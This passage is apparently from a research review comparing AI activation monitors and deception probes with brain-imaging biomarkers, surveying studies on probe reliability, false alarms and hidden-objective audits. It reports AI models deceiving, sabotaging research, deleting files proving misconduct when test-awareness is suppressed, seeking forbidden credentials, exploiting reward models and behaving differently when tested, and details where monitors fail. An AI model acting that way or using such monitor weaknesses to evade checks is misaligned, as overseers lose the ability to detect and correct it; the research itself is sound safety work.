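Probes trained on bare statements were much worse at catching misleading answers than false ones. Training on dialogues helped, but those probes may have been detecting answers that didn't fit the question rather than deception. Some of the misleading answers barely addressed what was asked. For example, the answer to what a hippopotamus eats could be a true statement about the prey of African predators. Berger also wrote the answers in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probes would work on a model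 that was trying to mislead someone.

Misleading truths are also harder to label than falsehoods, because the label depends on what the listener will conclude. Hopkins and colleagues had this difficulty with their own labeling rules. They told GPT-5 to judge content and not infer intent, but their definitions of a lie included "deliberately" leaving out important information. Berger suggests building probes to detect what a model expects its listener to believe, which would be closer to the usual meaning of deception.

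### Different probes for different deceptions

Even with good labels, "deception" may be too broad a category for one probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used Apollo's method to train 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. The instructions mattered about as much in Llama-3.3-70B.

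They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset, much as some brain-imaging researchers had picked their voxels. To check this, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice partly reflected a real difference between probes. On artificial datasets each built around one type of deception, the matching probe beat Apollo's for 12 of the 16 types,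 but it was among the best three for only eight.

The original probe did worst on a set of MASK scenarios about well-known facts, with an AUROC of 0.374. In one, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which fits what von Klinski and colleagues found about obedience. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

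Natarajan and colleagues advise companies to decide which kind of deception they fear and build a probe for it. This is sensible, and medical regulators similarly ask for a specific context of use, but it is less helpful to an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding. There may also be no pattern common to all deception for a universal probe to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it, because it chooses each move through a fresh search. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the same general difficulty of connecting a description of intent to the mechanism behind the behaviour.

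### Models trained to hide something

Researchers could also train a model to hide something, so that they know what it is hiding and don't have to guess. Anthropic's probes worked well on models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code, but it left open whether deception that arose naturally would be as easy to detect. Smith and colleagues object that such a model may only be responding to the trigger by reflex. Researchers would still have to check what the model believes, because training is only reliable at changing its behavior.

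Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made that check at the UK's AI Security Institute. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own. One believes the user is female. When it translates the user's sentences into French, it chooses feminine word endings and cites the user's sex in its written reasoning. If the user asks, it denies knowing. This is much better evidence of a lie than a contradiction between two chat replies, because the model acts on the belief it denies.

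Detectors did badly on these models. A probe of Apollo's type had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The team's own probe reached 0.65. Another AI that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it had an advantage, because they had used that reasoning to verify the lies.

They describe this as circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some way to detect the lie, so their test sets can contain only lies that someone can already detect. Depression researchers had a similar problem because they could check a scan's result only against a clinical interview.

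Smith and colleagues accept that written reasoning gives sound labels for current models. But it can't provide examples of deception that a model doesn't write down, which is where people most want an activation monitor. Studying deception in real use would avoid artificial stories, but there are usually more possible explanations for what the model did there. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but nobody could confirm this without examples of unwritten deception.

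### Targets that a reader can label

Labeling is much easier when the text itself contains what the detector should find. Google's misuse probes are meant to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, which a security expert can label by reading them. Experts will disagree about some cases, such as a question that either an attacker or a defender might ask, but they don't have to decide what the model believes.

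AI agents also leave records of what they do. Claude Mythos Preview wrote in a note that its script used no macro, and anyone could check that this was false by reading the script. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying agents because an action that contradicts a claim is better evidence than another claim.

| What the monitor should catch | How to label an example | Main doubt about the label |
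|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with a cyberattack | Read the request | Borderline requests |
| False reports about the model's own work | Compare the report with the record | Whether it was a mistake |
| Statements the model believes are false | Compare with its answers in a neutral setting | Whether the prompt changed its belief |
| Strategic deception | Infer its beliefs and goals | Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs |

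Detectors of strategic deception lack a reference standard, as brain-imaging biomarkers did, and the problem is probably worse for them because the scanner researchers at least knew what their volunteers believed. Monitors for cyberattack requests hardly have this problem, and their labels are probably better than a psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression. Good results on cyberattack requests are very weak evidence that a probe can detect deception, even though both kinds of monitor may use the same sort of probe on the same activations.

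## Do activation monitors hold up on new data and at affordable false-alarm rates?

Good labels alone would not make a monitor reliable. Psychiatric researchers had imperfect labels, but many of their models also failed on new patients because they had fitted noise, relied on a shortcut or never been compared with a simpler model. Activation monitors can fail in the same ways, and researchers have begun to test for each.

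### Probes on a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a null control for probes, similar to the scan of a dead salmon by Bennett's team. The control replaces the trained weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers. A probe trained on this network's activations told favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

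A probe can sort good reviews from bad ones using a random network because the network still turns each word into its own fixed list of numbers. The average over a review therefore works like a scrambled count of its words, and the probe can learn that the numbers for "terrible" usually come with a bad review. The probe's success doesn't show that the network represents the reviewer's opinion.

To avoid that mistake, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on many random networks and see how often the probe does as well as it did on the trained one:

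p = (1 + random networks on which the probe does at least as well) ÷ (1 + all random networks)

The team used 100 random networks, although 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because 1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to label parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. In a third test, probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia. Much of that information was already in the model's initial representation of the words, but probes on the trained model's final layers still did clearly better than probes on random ones.

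The test discounts information that was already in the words. It can't show that a probe detects the intended property, because a network also learns many other things in training that may correlate with that property. BERT and Pythia are also tiny by current standards, and a modern model might well pass the test on film reviews.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure:

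- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the data or the random starting point, or nobody corrected for running many tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best probe of the chosen type fits poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well.
- **Mismatch with the claim:** researchers show that a probe can read something from the activations, then report that the model uses it.

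Ordinary statistics handles estimation error, and random networks reveal much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem. For a monitor, non-identifiability means two probes can agree on every training example but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

The mismatch matters less for some monitors than for others. A company that wants to block requests for malware may not care whether its probe detects intent or only responds to suspicious words. But if the words are enough, a plain text classifier should work as well as the probe. Researchers ought to test this, because in the ADHD-200 competition the best diagnostic score came from a team that used no brain images.

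### Compliance detectors that ignore the rule

Some companies want monitors that check a model's output against a written rule. Suppose a rule requires firms to delete personal data within 90 days, and a firm has kept it for 400. The monitor should flag this, but not if the rule is changed to allow 500 days.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much compliance detectors depend on the rule and on the case they are given. Two of the co-authors, Seth and Sankarapu, had proposed adding activation classifiers to behavioural tests of AI models. The team built a probe from the difference between average activations on compliant and violating cases, and tried it in 20 areas of regulation. Its average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text, and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from an unrelated area. Only removing the case made a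 large difference, lowering the AUROC to 0.563.

The probe was mostly detecting that a case sounded like a violation, and much simpler methods did the same. A bag-of-words model, which uses only which words appear and how often, reached 0.896. A probe trained to tell good film reviews from bad ones, with no regulations in its training data, reached 0.914. Sadhu's team had committed in advance to requiring that its probe beat the best simple method in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but the probe did so in 11. An earlier calculation had given 13, partly because it accidentally left out the film-review probe.

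One possible excuse is that the test cases were too easy, so that no detector needed the rule. The team therefore wrote a new test in which neither the rule nor the case gives away the answer. An example in the same spirit would be:

| | Firm deletes the data after 30 days | Firm deletes the data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Violation | Compliant |

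On 200 sets of four like this, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it had to. The team's original probe scored 0.50 to 0.54, and a commercial-style guard model designed to take a policy as input scored 0.535. Training a new probe directly on the task raised the AUROC to 0.670 at best. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing when it had to answer in one word, but reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The task is therefore solvable, though apparently not by the quick detectors the team tried. The team used probes only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may do better.

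Sadhu and colleagues also trained the probe on ten datasets at a time and tested it on the eleventh. Its average AUROC across all eleven was 0.728. The bag-of-words model had the same average, but the two models' scores differed widely on some datasets. On the regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the bag-of-words model 0.523. On questions about lawyers' professional rules, the probe scored 0.549 and the bag-of-words model 0.865. An operator would need to know which kind of data to expect before choosing between them. Thresholds transferred to new datasets less well than rankings did. A threshold set on other datasets could produce false-positive rates of 77% to 94%.

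### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the strongest evidence against dismissing activation monitors. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, found that the probes failed badly on one important kind of input, and largely fixed the problem.

The team trained the probes on attack requests, ordinary traffic, harmless security questions that resemble attacks (such as how a famous breach worked), and conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious. Security experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions. The short attacks were all under 10,000 tokens long, but users can give Gemini about a million. To test the probes, the team hid malicious requests in very large collections of code, placing them at the start, at the end or just before the last block.

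| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe using only its highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 35.5% |
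| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

Averaging scores across tokens hides a short attack in a long prompt, just as it can hide a short lie in a long reply. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the many harmless tokens still outweigh them. Using only the highest scores caught every attack in the long prompts, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will nearly always look suspicious.

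The redesigned probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short malicious passage still stands out. The team trained the probe only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár's team designed the new probe knowing that long prompts were the problem. The result shows that developers can repair a known weakness, but not that the probe will work after a change nobody has thought of. The redesigned probe missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks in the last column, which suggests that it might not. Another Gemini model had rewritten each of these attacks as part of a story, and a further check confirmed that the response was still harmful.

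### A cheap probe with a careful second check

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. The redesigned probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. A language model could review all the flagged requests cheaply.

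Kramár and colleagues tested a system of this kind with two thresholds. It allows requests with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed about 8% of prompts, and the combined system made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another version did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error ranges are wide, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but there is little doubt about the savings. Doctors use the Alzheimer's blood test similarly, sending patients with unclear results for a PET scan.

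Google then put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's production-grade defence against jailbreaks uses a linear probe as its first stage and a probe combined with a separate classifier as its second. Anthropic measured the system's refusal rate during its first week on real traffic and judged it acceptable.

No brain scan for depression got as far as Google's probes, which had a target that experts could label, a team that looked for failures before release, and an inexpensive second check. The probes still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so they add a layer of protection but don't guarantee it.

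### When the model changes

A hospital can keep the same scanner for years, but AI companies often change their models. They may store a model's weights less precisely to make it smaller (quantization) or train it further on new data (fine-tuning). A probe built on the old model may then give wrong results on the new one.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two small models, then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the original probes on the updated versions. Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile, while the performance of probes that separated safe requests from unsafe ones with similar wording barely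 changed.

A small fall in AUROC could hide a more serious loss of detection at low false-positive rates. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the typical fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of those requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on these models, they recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, finds a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the original probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 of the failures on which Duan tried it, although by a lenient standard that required recovering only half the lost AUROC. The repaired probes for private information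 were about as good as the originals.

Duan worked alone and used models with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 2,520 results come from the same few models and datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 2,520 independent tests. The exact percentages may not apply to a large commercial model. Still, it would be reckless to assume that a probe works after fine-tuning without checking, and the check is easy if the operator has kept the original test set.

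Another approach is to build probes that don't depend on one model's internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by how similar a model's activations for it are to the same model's activations for several hundred reference texts. A probe trained on these similarities can run on another model that has processed the same references. When moved to a new model, these probes kept on average at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, the level of chance. They also held up better than ordinary probes after model updates. Some results were again well below the average. On one set of trick questions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

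### New kinds of deception

Deception probes perform worse on new data than cyberattack probes, partly because "deception" covers so many kinds of behavior. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios using Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on other datasets from Apollo Research. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the stock-trader scenario, and 0.606 on replies in which the model deliberately did badly on a test.

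Probes trained directly on the new datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations did contain the relevant information. The original probe had apparently learned features specific to the role-playing scenarios. To remove some of these, the researchers broke the activations into 100 patterns and asked a language model to describe each one and judge whether it would carry over to new data. A probe that used only the 19 most promising patterns raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on another. This is a short workshop paper on one small model. Its most useful finding is probably that the information is still present in the activations, which means better training could help.

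Broader training data may help more. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, each labelled by whether the AI says something that earlier text in the conversation shows to be false. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested the probes on AI agents doing simulated computer work, some of which also had instructions to carry out a hidden task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

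The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly ahead of the best language models that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model tested had a detection rate for sabotage steps 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a strong text monitor's. Performance also kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. These results make the poor performance of probes trained on a single scenario seem less likely to reflect a permanent limit.

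Hollinsworth and colleagues had more mixed results on hidden goals. Earlier probes had done little better than guessing on the models that Cooney's team trained to hide something. The new probes were tested on eight models, seven of them from that collection, and had an AUROC above 0.90 on five. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to say that it had not. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their best probes, so reading the activations seems to have added little beyond asking a well-chosen question on this task.

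Even the good results on sabotage leave some doubt about false alarms. The team set its 1% threshold on the same steps it used for testing, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in use. It also had to ask a more specific question on the longer tasks to keep false alarms down. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use.

### False alarms over a whole task

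An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, and a monitor that checks every step gets a fresh chance to be wrong each time. If its false-positive rate is 5% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless steps is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will interrupt 64% of harmless 20-step tasks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud argues that operators should count false alarms per task, since a person has to deal with an interrupted task regardless of its length. Steps in the same task often resemble each other, so false alarms may cluster and affect fewer tasks than this calculation suggests. But an operator who wants false alarms in only 5% of ten-step tasks should plan for a rate of about 0.5% per step. A rate of 1% per step,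 as in the sabotage tests, would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks if the steps were independent.

### A high AUROC and no detections

Gao also tested whether a monitor could predict when an agent would obey an instruction planted by an attacker. The agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read a document or message containing the instruction, and the monitor read the agent's activations just before its next move. Gao planned ten runs of each case because the agent might obey in one run and not in another.

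One probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual runs. If the scores for safe and unsafe runs had followed bell curves of equal width, the probe would have caught about 64% of the unsafe runs at a 5% false-positive rate. Gao then set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

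A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 8% of safe runs score higher than every unsafe run, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe run. A randomly chosen unsafe run then scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 8% is higher than every unsafe run's score, so the monitor catches no unsafe runs.

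Gao's threshold was especially sensitive to a few unusual safe runs. Gao scored each of 100 harmless calibration cases by its most suspicious safe run, then set the threshold at the second-highest score.

| What the monitor had to predict | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request was high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model would refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
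| Whether an agent would obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

The result of zero deserves some caution because Gao, a single author, studied one small agent and one type of attack. The test included 38 unsafe cases instead of the planned 40, and the probe that caught none was a secondary analysis (the main one caught two). With 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 8%, which would still be useless for most purposes.

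The results in the first two rows are more encouraging. Those monitors combined activations with text features, and at the 5% setting the text features alone caught only 38% and 61%. The thresholds were also stricter than necessary, with false-positive rates of 0.7% and 2.4%, so slightly lower thresholds would have caught more. Probes clearly helped here, though less than a buyer might expect from an AUROC above 0.93.

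*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a less extreme version of the same gap. A deception probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on new examples of the kind it was trained on, but 0.84 on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, it caught 13% of the bad cases at a false-positive rate of 0.8%, and 51% at 9.6%. Catching 88% required flagging about 40% of the harmless cases.

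### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Gao set no threshold for the web-browsing monitor because there were only 23 independent harmless cases to work with. An operator needs at least 59 such cases to be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is no higher than 5%.

The safest threshold the data can support is the highest score among the harmless cases. Its true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if none of those cases came from the top-scoring 5% of all harmless cases. For *n* independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, just below the 5% risk the operator is willing to take.

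A 1% false-positive rate requires 299 harmless cases by the same formula, and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995. The cases have to be independent, so ten runs of one task don't count as ten. With only the minimum number of cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, where the monitor may catch very little. With a larger sample, the operator can lower the threshold and keep the same guarantee.

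AI companies usually have plenty of harmless traffic but very few examples of what they want to detect. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that this may be enough data to train a useful probe. However, one of its main tests was detecting spam, and according to the paper, the result may not extend to new and complex kinds of misalignment.

Even with a large sample, a monitor's false-alarm rate may not hold if the cases in use are different. In the planted-instruction test, Gao had enough harmless cases to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. On new harmless cases, the rate was 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for a version that also used the text. If the new cases had been like the old ones, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred by chance less than once in 500 tries.

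## Which causes of failure do not carry over to AI models?

Activation monitors share several weaknesses with brain scans, including doubtful labels and thresholds that become unreliable on new data. But AI researchers can record all of a model's activations, rerun the same input, change one internal pattern and observe the effect, or build a model with a secret and test whether auditors find it. None of this is possible with a patient. These abilities remove some of the causes of failure in brain imaging, though often less completely than they seem to.

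### Exact and repeatable measurement

Brain imagers have to infer what neurons were doing from blood oxygen, averaged over voxels that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. An AI researcher copies the numbers the model computed, which for Llama-3.3-70B is 655,360 numbers per token.

Running the same text through the same model twice gives almost exactly the same measurements. Test-retest reliability is therefore close to 1, compared with an average of about 0.4 for task fMRI, so measurement noise does not shrink the observed difference between groups. There is also no head movement to correct for.

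AI monitors also benefit from exact timing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception at the token where it gave the answer, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, although such descriptions can miss things. An fMRI signal lags by several seconds, so it could hardly support such a fine distinction.

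A model's behaviour is less repeatable than its activations. In another experiment, the same team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even one, but this result depended on the size of the reward and on tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model. The team could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

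Exact readings also do not settle what the activations mean. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognised a test, using a probe and a tool that translated activations into text. The two tools' results were only weakly correlated, although both read activations from the same model. Measurement error cannot explain the disagreement, because the activations were measured exactly.

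### The microprocessor that nobody decoded

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much complete data would help neuroscientists. They used neuroscientists' methods for studying brains on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment.

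One method was to disable a single transistor and see what stopped working. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. Transistors do simple things, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game may need an operation that the others don't. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods found patterns much like those in papers about the brain. None of them revealed how the chip carries out its instructions, which engineers already knew because they had designed it.

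This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to use a model's activations to certify that it has no hidden goals. It matters less for a monitor with a narrow task, because a probe that reliably detects requests for help with a cyberattack is useful even if nobody knows how the model works.

Nanda draws a similar conclusion from his own field in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of the most useful results so far, he says, came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, and attempts at near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to it. His team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders were good for coming up with unexpected explanations, but simple probes worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

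### Why activations add nothing to a full transcript

A model computes its activations from its input, so anyone with the model and the full input could compute them again. In a strict sense, then, a probe can't find anything that the text leaves out, though people sometimes describe probes as mind readers.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* puts this formally. Let *O* be everything that an observer can see, *A* the activations, and *Y* whatever the monitor should predict, such as whether an agent will obey a planted instruction. If *O* includes the model's whole input, then *A* = *f*(*O*), where *f* is the model's own calculation, and

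*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

The left side is how much the activations reveal about *Y* to someone who already knows *O*. It is zero because any rule *h*(*A*) that uses the activations equals *h*(*f*(*O*)), which uses only the text.

However, the second version of the rule includes running the model. Nobody can do that in their head, and a separate AI that reads the transcript doesn't have the first model's weights. A chess position already determines whether White can force a win, but most people need a computer to find out. Probes can similarly make information much easier to extract, which is probably why the best probes Hollinsworth's team built caught more sabotage than a strong text monitor did.

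The limit does mean that a probe does not provide independent evidence. If it flags an innocent-looking transcript, the cause lies in how that model processes that text, and a good enough analysis of the model and the text would find it. A comparison with a text monitor is also fair only if the text monitor receives everything the model received. Otherwise, the probe may do better simply because the model was given confidential instructions that the text monitor was not.

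Brain scans do not have this limit. A patient's brain reflects genes, injuries and years of experience that never come up in an interview, so a scan could in principle reveal something the interview does not. Brain imagers therefore had more to gain from looking inside than developers of AI monitors do, but their instruments were much worse.

### Changing the model and watching what happens

Most psychiatric imaging studies could only report correlations. Surgeons can briefly disable a small area of the brain, but no one can directly remove a patient's suspicion that he is taking part in an experiment. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did something close to this with an AI model.

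Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the problem they faced. The model behaved perfectly on several tests of misconduct, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. To find out whether this explained its good behaviour, the researchers recorded its activations after a sentence stating that the assistant was undergoing testing, and again after a sentence stating that it was talking to a user. Subtracting the second set from the first gave a direction, *v*, associated with being tested. They then pushed the model the other way at every token:

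new activations = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is the original list of activations and α sets the strength. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The team tried 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from a sparse autoencoder.

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, before the change | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a chance to misbehave unseen | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
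| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model could delete files that proved its misconduct. It normally refused without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

Choosing the most effective of 14 directions exaggerates the effect. But ten random patterns from the sparse autoencoder produced no misconduct in the first test, so a strong disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The control is less exact for the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, because the team did not match their strength to that of the random patterns.

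The results are mildly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5. Even at its worst, it misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. The researchers also point out that Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily scheming, because recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

They then checked whether the patterns they had suppressed also explained ordinary variation in behaviour. They collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, without suppressing anything, and tried to predict misconduct from how active four of the patterns were. The predictions were better than chance, but weak. A pattern can therefore change behaviour when researchers suppress it and still be a poor basis for a monitor.

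Results from later models were mixed. Anthropic reported that suppressing awareness of testing in an earlier version of Mythos Preview made it somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but had little effect on deception or self-preservation. Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

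### How an intervention can mislead

Suppose a model has two components, either of which is enough to make it refuse a harmful request. A researcher tests each component and finds that the model still refuses when she disables either one alone. She might conclude that neither component matters, but the model would comply if she disabled both.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes overdetermination as common in neural networks, meaning that other pathways often compensate for a missing part. Disabling combinations of components would help, but there are too many to test. With 1,000 components, a researcher would need 1,000 experiments to disable each one individually and 499,500 to disable every pair.

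The financial crimes test is therefore hard to interpret. The model's good behaviour may have had nothing to do with being tested, which is Anthropic's interpretation, but a second pathway that the researchers didn't suppress could have produced the same result of zero. A clear change in behaviour after an intervention is good evidence that something in the model matters, while no change is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

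The strength of the intervention can also matter. Anthropic studied a case in which Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it was not supposed to use. Weakening an internal pattern associated with unsafe code reduced the searching. Moderately strengthening the pattern also reduced it, because the model became more likely to recognise the action as unsafe and refuse. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. A researcher who tried only one strength could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

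### Models with a secret that the researchers know

Researchers can't give a volunteer schizophrenia to test whether a scan detects it. AI researchers can run a similar test by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, the model first read documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

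The model also began to exploit preferences that this later training had never rewarded. This suggests that it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had complained that researchers often can't tell the two apart.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helps, but the result does support giving auditors more than black-box access.

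The auditing exercise supports giving auditors access to training data at least as strongly as access to activations. When Fraser-Taliente's team repeated it with AI agents as auditors, agents that could search only the early training documents found the Oxford study almost at once by searching for terms like "reward model". Translating activations into text gave them no further advantage. Agents with all the training data did worse because they spent most of their time searching the later material. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the exercise. They revealed individual quirks, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

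The translation tool helped agents most when they had no training data, as is the case for most outside auditors. However, the researchers had changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old scheme undervalued it. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports they had marked by hand, but it may still have favoured their own tool a little.

Researchers now have many more models whose hidden behaviours are known. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours. It also lists a study that, according to its title, found that the company's usual pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

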